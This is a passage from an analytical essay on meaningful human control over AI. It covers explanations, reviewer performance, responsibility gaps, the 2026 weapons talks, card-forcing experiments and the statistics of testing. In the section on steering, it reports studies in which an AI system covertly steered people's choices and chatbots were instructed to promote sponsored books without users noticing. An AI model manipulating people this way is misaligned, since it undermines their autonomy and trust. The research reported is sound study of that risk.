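Robbins thinks that a general requirement for AI to explain its decisions would defeat its own purpose. He compares it to the rule in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, under which only an insane airman may stop flying missions, but asking to stop proves that he is sane. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a decision requires an explanation, a person must be able to check that the considerations behind it are acceptable.
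2. A person can check this only if they already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows this can write those considerations into an ordinary program, whose reasons are there to read.
4. Therefore machine learning is unnecessary for any decision that requires an explanation.

Robbins illustrates this with two explanations from an imagined loan model. In one, the model rejected an applicant for being short and living in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. In the other, it accepted an applicant with low debts compared with savings and a high income compared with rent. A loan officer who can tell that the first is terrible and the second is fine must know what counts as a good reason. He concludes that the bank could have written a program using the good reasons from the start.

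The third premise is the weakest, because recognising a bad reason is much easier than listing all the good ones. The officer knows that height is irrelevant without a complete theory of lending. Wood and Rebera, who argue for relying on human judgment when using opaque systems, hold that people's sense of what matters in a situation can't be reduced to rules. If they are right even some of the time, people can check a reason they couldn't have programmed.

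Even a complete list of good reasons would not be enough to write a program, because the bank would also need to know how to combine them. Suppose everyone agrees that 20 details on the application form are acceptable, and the bank divides each into three levels, such as low, medium and high income. That gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible combinations. The bank would still have to work out how much a high income should make up for a short employment record, and whether this depends on the applicant's savings. A model can estimate that from past loans. A faithful explanation would then let the officer check that nothing outside the list had affected the result.

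Robbins discusses a case in which the model's reason is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. If a medical model based a diagnosis on a very specific eye colour, doctors would not know whether to accept the diagnosis. Robbins says they could investigate and, if the eye colour did indicate the disease, add it to an ordinary program. But the explanation would have been useful before they finished investigating, because it would have given them a reason to hold back and order another test. In Robbins's terms, they could challenge the output before they knew whether to accept or overrule it.

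Robbins is still right that an explanation can't justify a decision to someone who has no way of assessing it. He imagines a model that explains each brushstroke of a modern painting. Since nobody agrees on what justifies a brushstroke, the explanation gives no grounds for rejecting one. If most of the factors in a loan model were equally unfamiliar, explanations would not help the officer much. Robbins is also right that when the good reasons are few and easy to combine, the bank should write them down instead of using machine learning.

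Robbins would use opaque models only for decisions that don't require explanations. One example is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it can't cause harm, since someone whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. In a footnote he thanks a colleague for the objection that operators may stop looking for cardiac arrests that the program hasn't flagged. The objection is serious, because those patients would be worse off.

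His other main example is a program that identifies cancerous moles better than dermatologists but performs poorly on dark skin. Skin colour isn't one of the program's reasons for its answers, so a doctor could read a sensible explanation for every output without discovering that the program is less accurate for some patients. Explanations can therefore be insufficient for control, and some control is possible without them.

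### Control for one purpose but not another

How much a missing explanation matters may depend on what people want from the output. Ratti adapts tracking and tracing to science and calls the result *epistemic control*. A method satisfies tracking if scientists can establish that it meets the standards of their field, and tracing if they can use those standards to say how it produced its result. Ratti treats this control as a matter of degree. Biologists have a lot of it over the polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA, because they can check every step against agreed benchmarks.

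Ratti's main example is cancer genomics. Biologists who want to explain how a cancer develops need to know which genes and processes are involved and how they fit together. A model with a huge number of features doesn't give them this, even if its predictions are excellent. But biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular types. Ratti thinks opacity does not reduce their control over that task, because they can compare the model's classification with clinical and laboratory measures.

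People also decide which errors count most. Let P, the precision, be the proportion of the model's tumour reports that are correct, and let R, the recall, be the proportion of actual tumours that it reports. A common way to combine them is

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

where a larger β gives more importance to recall. Suppose one model has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has the reverse. With β = 1 both score 0.72. With β = 2 the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.82, and with β = 0.5 these scores are the other way round. The choice of β depends on whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. A doctor can answer that without knowing anything about the model's weights.

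Ratti uses this kind of choice to reject Humphreys's suggestion that machine learning pushes people away from the centre of science. He is right that people keep a great deal of influence, but opacity can reduce their control over classification too, unless the checks are varied enough. In his own example of a shortcut, a network classifies images as showing cancer by using non-medical information in them. If the laboratory comparison uses images from the same hospital, the shortcut may go unnoticed.

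Ratti accepts that control over such tools is only partial, because the tools also influence people's goals. Biologists whose models are good at classification may begin to prefer questions about classification to questions about causes. Similarly, a bank with a model that predicts defaults might come to treat default risk as the only thing that matters in a loan.

### Trained judgment

Wood and Rebera look for control in the people who use opaque systems, mainly soldiers. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler who notices small signs of what the animal is about to do. They say operators should get to know a system as they would a new colleague, by learning what it does well and when it is close to its limits. In some situations, this would let operators use the system responsibly without an explanation of its outputs.

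Wood and Rebera would leave an opaque system switched off by default. Their exception depends on treating judgment as a resource that can run out. Suppose a commander can deal with the present threats herself but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. No colleague has time to help, and no simpler system would save her enough effort. She might then let an opaque system launch interceptors against incoming missiles, within set limits, and save her judgment for harder decisions. Wood and Rebera imagine judgment as a meter that runs from 100 to 0. Someone who has handed over a task should finish the day close to 0, because otherwise they could have done it themselves.

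Wood and Rebera address two objections about users. The first is that some users will lack the necessary judgment. They reply that superiors, who should know their subordinates, can withhold the system from those users. The second is that users may lose their skills. Not using the system by default should help prevent this, but Wood and Rebera admit they have no sure remedy if people always hand over the same task first.

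Another problem with the meter is that a commander rarely knows how long a battle will last, and one who plans to finish close to 0 has no reserve for a surprise. Tired people are also poor judges of how tired they are.

The comparison with animal handlers is weaker at the bank. A handler sees at once how the animal reacts, but a loan officer gets no such feedback on refusals and could become very confident about the model and still be wrong. Experience can help people decide whether to use a model and for what, but it is less likely to help them identify which particular output is wrong. Wood and Rebera make the more modest claim that judgment is one layer of protection among several, which is reasonable.

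### Who is to blame?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. He reasoned that if the makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict its behaviour, it is unfair to blame them for it, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose its own targets, the commander did not order this attack, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

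Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp replied in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps. They argued that some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame, as happens without machines too, and that the blame for others belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed a machine to be too risky. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's discussion of Fischer and Ravizza includes a similar case, in which people settle an important matter by tossing a coin. They can't predict how the coin will land, but they can't blame it either, because they chose to rely on it.

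This reply is convincing where people knew they were taking a risk, as Iris did with her box and the bank does with its model. Even when the firm understands the model's limits and the bank feels responsible, the gap is smaller than it seems, because the firm should have told the bank about the nurses and the bank should have asked. The question is harder when everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the harm. Blame may then be inappropriate, although the law can still make someone pay compensation, since some kinds of liability don't depend on fault.

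But closing the gap doesn't give anyone more control over the model. If the bank accepts full responsibility for refusing Dana, she has someone to complain to, but the next applicant may receive an equally bad estimate.

### What governments promised in November 2026

Governments have not agreed on what meaningful human control requires, even for weapons. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) included the question of when human control over a weapon stops being meaningful. On 21 November 2026, the countries in that convention ended a conference in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia, which could block the mandate because the convention's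 128 members decide by consensus. Experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

The disagreement is partly about whether new rules are needed. Russia argued, as the British government had in 2013, that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Existing law may well forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, but as the campaign group Article 36 pointed out in 2013, it does not explicitly require meaningful human control over each attack.

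Nine days after the Geneva decision, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI. Its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This resembles Lord Astor's 2013 promise but covers far more than weapons. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the day before Burnham's call, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute had written to him that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

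If "control" in Burnham's principle means complete control, the letter implies that nobody can currently keep the promise. If it means the power to switch a system off, many organisations can already keep the promise, though switching a system off is not always safe. Case-by-case control would require much more. A bank, for example, would need staff with enough time, information and authority to overrule its model, and experiments would need to test whether those staff catch its mistakes.

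It would be more practical for governments to demand tracking and tracing. They could require evidence of how a system behaves in varied circumstances, and a named person who understands its limits and will answer for it. The Manchester Compact, an agreement Burnham hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, all of which could contribute to such a standard. But a promise that humans will control "AI systems" has the ambiguity that UNIDIR noticed in the debate on weapons. A government could keep that promise by supervising the companies that make the models, and still leave Dana with nobody who can reconsider her refusal.

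## Does a person who reviews each output control the system?

Suppose the bank responds to Dana's complaint by requiring a loan officer, Marcus, to review the file and the model's estimate, then confirm or overrule each decision before it goes out. If Marcus corrected every bad decision and left every good one alone, every final decision would be acceptable. The bank would then have complete control over its lending, even if nobody knew why the model had produced any of its estimates.

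Marcus will probably feel that he is in control, because he reads the file and presses a button when he could have pressed the other one. Psychologists call this feeling of controlling events through one's own actions the *sense of agency*. But he is actually in control only if his decision determines what happens to the applicant and he decides differently when the model is wrong than when it is right. Experiments with card tricks show that people can easily feel in control when they are not.

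### Three ways to force a card

*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) sorts magicians' forcing techniques by where the magician interferes. The magician can bias a spectator's choice, make the result independent of the choice, or decide afterwards what the choice meant.

In the Position Force, a magician lays four cards face down in a row and asks a spectator to push one forward. Most people use their right hand, and the third card from their left is the easiest to reach, so the magician puts the target card there to bias the choice. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) tested this on 200 people at a university. Overall, 52% pushed the target card, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Those who pushed it felt as free as those who pushed another card. In the first of the two experiments, they guessed on average that 40% of people would make the same choice,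 when 55% did.

The force was weaker when people were told to choose a card and then push it. In the second experiment, 36% of them took the target, compared with 60% of those told to "push a card". With about 50 people in each group, 36% is hard to distinguish from chance. People who took a different card typically said they had first thought of taking the target but changed their minds.

In *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* (2013), Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues tested two other ways of biasing a choice on 31 strangers in a shopping mall. A professional magician arranged for one card to stay visible slightly longer than the rest as he flicked through the deck, and asked each spectator to pick a card by eye. He then held out the deck and timed his movements so that the target card reached the spectator's fingers just as they took one. The first technique worked on 14 people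 and the second on 17. When a technique failed, the magician used sleight of hand to produce the right card anyway. Spectators then rated how free they had felt, on a scale the researchers converted to run from 0 (free) to 1 (forced). The average was 0.14 when the technique had worked and 0.11 when it had failed, a difference that chance could easily explain.

In a laboratory follow-up, 20 people watched videos of a magician flicking through a deck. They chose the card that stayed visible longest in 21% of trials, about ten times the chance rate. Showing a card for 120 to 200 milliseconds made people more likely to choose it without making them feel forced, but beyond 200 milliseconds they began to notice the influence. Seven of the 20 could tell fairly well when the display had influenced them, and five could hardly tell at all.

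Marcus is in a similar position if his screen shows the model's estimate and highlights the "refuse" button before he opens Dana's file. He can still approve the loan, but the screen may change how often he approves such loans.

In the Criss-Cross Force, a spectator makes a free choice that has no effect on the result. The magician starts with the target card on top of the deck. The spectator cuts the deck anywhere, lifting off the upper part and putting it to one side. The magician lays the rest of the deck crosswise on top of that part and makes small talk. The magician then lifts the upper pile and points to the card underneath as the one the spectator cut to, though it is the card that started on top of the deck.

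In *The apparent action causation*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) performed this trick for 30 people. For another 30, they swapped the piles so that the cut did determine the card. Only two of the people whose card was forced worked out what had happened. Both groups rated their control over the card similarly, averaging 47 out of 100, though 60 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

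Even the people whose cut counted had very little control. They determined which card they got, but they could not see the faces, so they could not aim for a particular card. A reviewer can be in the same position. Marcus's button may decide whether Dana gets her loan, but if he cannot tell a good estimate from a bad one, he cannot aim for the right decision.

Marcus's button might also have no effect. Another program could cancel any loan he approves that is above the cut-off of 0.25. The bank can easily check this by having him overrule some test cases and seeing which letters go out.

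Magicians can also reinterpret a choice after the spectator has made it, a technique called equivoque or "the magician's choice". Suppose the target is again the third of four cards. The magician asks the spectator to touch two cards. If the target is one of them, the magician keeps those two and removes the others; if not, the magician removes the two the spectator touched. The magician then asks the spectator to touch one of the remaining two cards. If the spectator touches the target, the magician calls it "your card". Otherwise, the magician removes the touched card and leaves the target. The trick works because "touch" doesn't specify whether the spectator is keeping or discarding a card.

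*The Magician's Choice*, by Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn, reports that none of the 97 people in the main analysis of the first experiment saw through the trick, although for 46% of them the experimenter kept the cards they touched in one round and discarded them in the other. They rated their freedom at 80 out of 100 and their impact on the result at 53. In a second experiment, 50 people went through the procedure three times in a row, and their ratings of their impact did not fall.

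However, a rating of about 50 is weak evidence that someone believed they were in control. In a third experiment, the experimenter used equivoque to steer some people to Paris from a choice of four holiday destinations, and told others from the start that they would get Paris. The first group rated their impact at 62, but even the people who knew the result in advance gave an average of 44. The difference between the groups is better evidence, as is how few people discovered the method.

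The bank could reinterpret Marcus's decisions without meaning to deceive anyone. He might tick a box marked "reviewed" to record that he opened a file, and a year later the bank might show a regulator that tick as proof that an officer agreed with the refusal.

In all these tricks, the spectator really does something, such as touching a card or cutting the deck. Toida suggests that this helps people believe they also controlled the rest of the trick. The idea still needs testing, but it fits Marcus's situation, because he really does read the files.

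### Steering without a magician

Forcing also works in conversation. In *Would you be impressed*, Siskind, Nichols and Gomez (2024) adapted principles from magic, including forcing, for the script of a small social robot. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026), which Toida describes, an AI system steered people towards a target fixed in advance. It narrowed the options with questions, used ambiguous wording, and had other approaches ready in case one failed. Participants still reported relatively high levels of agency.

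In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how far a chatbot could change people's choices. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book, which they could keep or exchange for a dollar, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one, which is close to chance. When they talked to a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61% did, and only 22% of that group noticed any bias. Warning people and labelling the books "Sponsored" reduced the share who chose a sponsored book only to 55.5%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Most people who had decided to keep their book still kept it after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

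This is a reason to doubt that a notice on Marcus's screen saying "this estimate may be wrong" would protect applicants much. But choosing a book for oneself has no right answer, so the experiment did not test whether people can spot mistakes.

In each of these experiments, somebody wanted a particular result. The magician had a target card, and Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots what to promote. The bank's model was trained to predict defaults and was not rewarded for getting Marcus to agree. The forcing experiments therefore give no reason to think that it manipulates him, but they do show that his feeling that he decided freely is poor evidence that nothing influenced him.

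Influence can be unintentional. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) points out that any way of presenting options, even a random one, affects the person choosing. Ordinary conversations with language models also influence what people want from them. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), Kim, Mindel and colleagues used a language model to analyse 638 real conversations in which people worked on tasks such as programming and writing. The chatbots made 11–26% of the contributions that shaped the goals, mostly by adding detailed requirements. When the researchers showed ten users an analysis of who had contributed what, the users' own ratings shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The sample was small, but these users had clearly misjudged their part in the work. Marcus may make the same mistake if he asks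 a chatbot to help him write up his reasons for a refusal.

But Marcus has some advantages over a spectator at a magic show, because he can compare Dana's payslip with the form or phone her. People who suspect a machine of steering them also sometimes test it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 11 of 22 participants systematically tested what their chatbot could do, and one tried to catch it making mistakes about the current year.

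### Twenty wrong outputs in a thousand

Whether Marcus improves the bank's decisions depends on how often he catches a wrong output and how often he overrules a correct one. Suppose he reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Let c be the share of the wrong outputs that he corrects, and s the share of the 980 correct outputs that he spoils by overruling them. The number of errors after his review is

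20 × (1 − c) + 980 × s.

Without him there would have been 20.

| Wrong outputs he corrects | Correct outputs he spoils | Errors he misses | Errors he adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5% | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| 60% | 1% | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 60% | 2% | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 90% | 2% | 2 | 20 | 22 |

Review lowers the number of errors only if 980 × s is less than 20 × c, so s must be less than c/49. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors must therefore spoil less than about 1.2% of the correct outputs. In the last row of the table, Marcus catches 90% of the errors and still leaves the bank slightly worse off, because correct outputs far outnumber errors.

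If the model improves, Marcus will find it harder to reduce errors. Suppose the firm retrains it and only 5 outputs in 1,000 are wrong. If Marcus still corrects 60% of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct outputs, he misses 2 errors and adds about 10, for a total of about 12 instead of 5. His review now does the bank more harm than good, although he is as skilled as before.

These totals give every error equal weight. If Marcus catches 12 errors and adds 20, the review is still worthwhile if the errors he catches are, on average, more than about 1.6 times as bad as the ones he adds. That could easily be true if he catches refusals that would have made people lose their homes and the errors he adds are small loans the bank can write off.

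He may also do better by reviewing fewer files. Suppose the 100 estimates closest to the cut-off include 12 of the 20 errors, and Marcus reviews only those 100. If he corrects 60% of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct outputs, the total number of errors falls to about 15, compared with 28 if he reviews everything at the same rates. But he will never see the errors far from the cut-off, which can occur when a model relies on irrelevant information.

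Marcus would have complete control only if he corrected every wrong output without changing any correct ones, no matter what applications people submitted. This is more realistic for outputs he could check immediately, such as a face match, than for a prediction of Dana's risk of default.

### When reviewers helped

Researchers have measured how people perform in Marcus's position, starting with models much weaker than today's. Most early research on the risk scores used in American courts was about their accuracy and fairness. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) names Ben Green and Yiling Chen as an exception because they studied how the scores affect human decisions. In 2019, Green and Chen had people recruited online predict the risk that defendants posed if released before trial. People who saw a computer's risk score still made worse predictions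 than the score alone. They could not judge how accurate the score was, or how accurate they were themselves. Seeing the scores also led them to rate Black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky. These people were not judges, so the results may not carry over to a courtroom.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), which also asked people to predict risks, shows the difficulty of the reviewer's task more clearly. When participants always received an algorithm's prediction, it was more accurate than their own first guess in only 42% of cases. Some of the other cases were probably ties, because both predictions came in steps of 10 percentage points. Even if an algorithm is better on average, a reviewer who wants to improve on it has to recognise the cases in which it isn't.

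*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. The paper compared different tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The results varied enormously between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

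Much of the variation depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both together |
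|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI alone made 270 errors, while people and the AI together made 310, so people introduced 40 more errors than they corrected. For every 1,000 birds, people and the AI together made 100 errors, so people corrected at least 170 of the AI's 270 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement, which would explain both results.

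AI has improved a great deal since 2023 and now does better alone than most people on many tasks. If the pattern still holds, reviewers will make the results worse on more tasks than they did in those experiments. The bank might keep Marcus anyway, because the law may require a human decision or because he may know things the form leaves out, such as that Dana starts a better job next month. The comparison with people working alone is then more relevant, and in that comparison the AI helped.

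People's sense of autonomy is a poor guide to their accuracy. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) found that people felt more autonomous when they could make the choice themselves, but were more accurate when the system took that choice away, because its advice was very good. A bank that chose between review procedures by asking officers whether they felt in charge could easily pick the less accurate one.

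### Why explanations can make review worse

Reviewers often miss errors because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. They may follow bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it. For example, an emergency operator might miss a cardiac arrest because a program did not detect it. Vaccaro and colleagues call this overreliance and note that people also ignore good suggestions.

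Laziness is only part of the reason. With 20 wrong outputs in 1,000, Marcus sees 49 correct ones for every error. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the whole batch will take him 167 hours, or more than eight hours per error. He comes to feel that checking is a waste of time, and he would need unusual discipline to read the thousandth file as carefully as the first.

An explanation meant to help Marcus review an output can also give him a reason to agree with it. Suppose his screen lists Dana's high debts relative to her income as the main reason for her refusal. That is a respectable reason, so he confirms the refusal, but a clerk has left a digit out of her income. The explanation is faithful, since the model did respond to the ratio, but it leads Marcus to judge the reason instead of checking the income figure. Unfaithful explanations are even more dangerous, because a program can produce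 a plausible sentence for a wrong estimate as easily as for a right one.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people on whether seeing inside a model helps. The models worked identically but differed in how many details they used and whether participants could see how those details were turned into a prediction. People who saw a clear model with few details were better at predicting what it would do, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. People who could see inside a model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, probably because they had too much information to take in.

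This is a problem for the view that control requires knowing why a model produces its outputs. Those participants knew more about the model than the others but corrected fewer of its serious errors. Explanations could still be useful to other people. An engineer with a week to investigate one strange estimate can do more with an explanation than someone working through a long series of cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

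An average close to zero can also hide two opposite effects. Suppose that without explanations Marcus accepts 40% of the wrong outputs and 95% of the correct ones. He misses 8 errors and adds 49, for a total of 57. With explanations, he trusts the system more and accepts 55% of the wrong outputs and 99% of the correct ones. He misses 11 errors and adds 10, for a total of 21. The explanations have made him worse at catching errors, yet the total has fallen by more than half, to about what it would be if he confirmed everything without reading it. To detect this, the bank would have to know which outputs were wrong, and it cannot know that for the applicants it refuses.

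## Can testing stand in for an explanation?

Marcus can't catch every bad estimate as it comes up, and an explanation on his screen may make him worse at catching them. The bank could instead test the model thoroughly before using it and trust it because it passed, much as doctors trust a drug after a trial. How much the bank can rely on testing depends on what good results can guarantee about outputs nobody has seen.

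### Trust based on a good record

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that people have good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if they can't say how the process works. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this view to computer simulations, which Humphreys had described as too fast and complex for anyone to follow. Their version, *computational reliabilism*, allows researchers to believe a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good espresso from a bad machine may be luck.

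Someone still has to show that the simulation is reliable, using methods that are reliable themselves. Durán and Formanek call this a "retrospective reliability chain", and they admit that they can't say where it ends. They describe four sources of evidence:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
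- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one of them had 5–10% more people falling ill.
- *Track record.* Researchers know which techniques have worked before and which have failed.
- *Expert knowledge.* Experts choose the assumptions and notice implausible results, but their opinion is weak evidence by itself.

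Some of this evidence is harder to get for the bank's model. The bank can validate the model by comparing its estimates with what borrowers later did. Verification is harder because nobody wrote down the rule that the finished network is supposed to follow. The software firm could train five networks and check whether they agree, but networks trained on the same loan records may all make the same mistake.

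*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends computational reliabilism to algorithms in general. It looks for "reliability indicators" outside the algorithm, such as performance measures and the skills of the people who maintain it. One of its examples is an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals. The indicators would show that the algorithm is unreliable, even though its transparency might seem to justify believing the label. A discussion in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) objects that the indicators are still unclear, and that acting on a result may call for stricter standards than believing it. The second objection applies to the bank, which acts on its estimates, and reliability "most of the time" falls far short of complete control.

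### From 299 tests to three million

Testing alone could give complete control only if the bank tried every input. This may be possible for a simple model. If each application had 20 details with three possible levels each, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations, and a computer that tested a million a second could try them all in under an hour. But someone would still have to decide which estimates were acceptable.

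Nobody could test a language model on every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible 1,000-word prompts. A computer that tried a billion billion of them a second for more than twice the age of the universe would get through about 10³⁶.

Testers therefore have to take a sample. If the model fails on a proportion p of inputs, a randomly chosen test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability

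(1 − p)ⁿ.

To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs so many tests that a model this bad would pass them all no more than 5% of the time. That means

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p).

For small p, this is roughly 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 |

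A tester who is willing to accept one failure needs 473 tests instead of 299 to rule out a rate of 1 in 100.

A bank with 100,000 applications a year and a failure rate of 1 in 100 would make 1,000 bad decisions a year, so 299 successful tests are not very reassuring. No number of successful tests can show that the failure rate is zero, and ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take about three million tests. The computer could produce the estimates quickly, but if a person needed ten minutes to judge each one, judging them all would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years for one full-time employee.

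### Right once and right every time

Asking a model each question once also reveals little about whether it would answer correctly again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and each group repeats one type of task with different details, such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

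Kelly and colleagues compared the usual score, which is the percentage of single answers that are right, with a much stricter one. The strict score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, making 16 correct answers in a row. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

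where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. With five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, or one in three, although the usual score would be 83%. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the group.

| Model | Single answers right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
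| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its strict score would have been about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. It did better because it got about 2% of the questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. An average failure rate of 2% can therefore mean that everyone faces a small risk, or that a few people get a bad result every time. If Dana is one of those few, running her application again won't help.

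Success on one question was also a poor guide to success on very similar ones. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a group, its wrong answers were usually all on one of the four questions, and it answered the other three correctly all six times. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of the question. That version accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three together for only 11. Someone who understood how the models handled the pictures might have predicted which version would cause trouble, but a tester could find out only by trying them.

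These results exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one earlier model had failed. People also made mistakes when they tried one question from each group. They answered 90.8% correctly, which is lower than the best models' scores for single answers. Nobody measured whether people could give 16 correct answers in a row.

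### A million years of testing

Engineers encountered the limits of testing long before modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. These figures assume that the chance of failure per input stays constant, and if it changes over time, even more testing is necessary.

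Faster testing helps with some systems. According to Butler and Finelli, if each test took a tenth of a second, testers would need about 1.3 years to examine a system that receives one input a day. The bank's model could run each test even faster. But they add that testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct. For loans, that step is the slow part of testing.

Repairing the program after each failure doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough for a ten-hour mission, and just finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

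Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone who starts with no opinion about a program should conclude when it runs for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Someone who already had strong reasons to trust the program could be more confident, but those reasons would also need evidence. The maker's past success provides only a little evidence. If a firm's previous ten products all met the required standard, a similar calculation gives a chance of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next one will.

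Another idea is to use several programs and let them vote. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Separate teams can find the same part of a problem difficult. Models from different companies also fail on the same problems, as the spatial reasoning question showed, so a bank that bought three models and followed the majority could still get the same wrong answer from all three.

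Testing therefore can't establish extreme reliability, but a bank doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. British guidelines for nuclear power, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, sensibly never let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 successful tests can support a claim that strong, and designers who need more safety have to get it from somewhere else.

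### When the test is unlike the job

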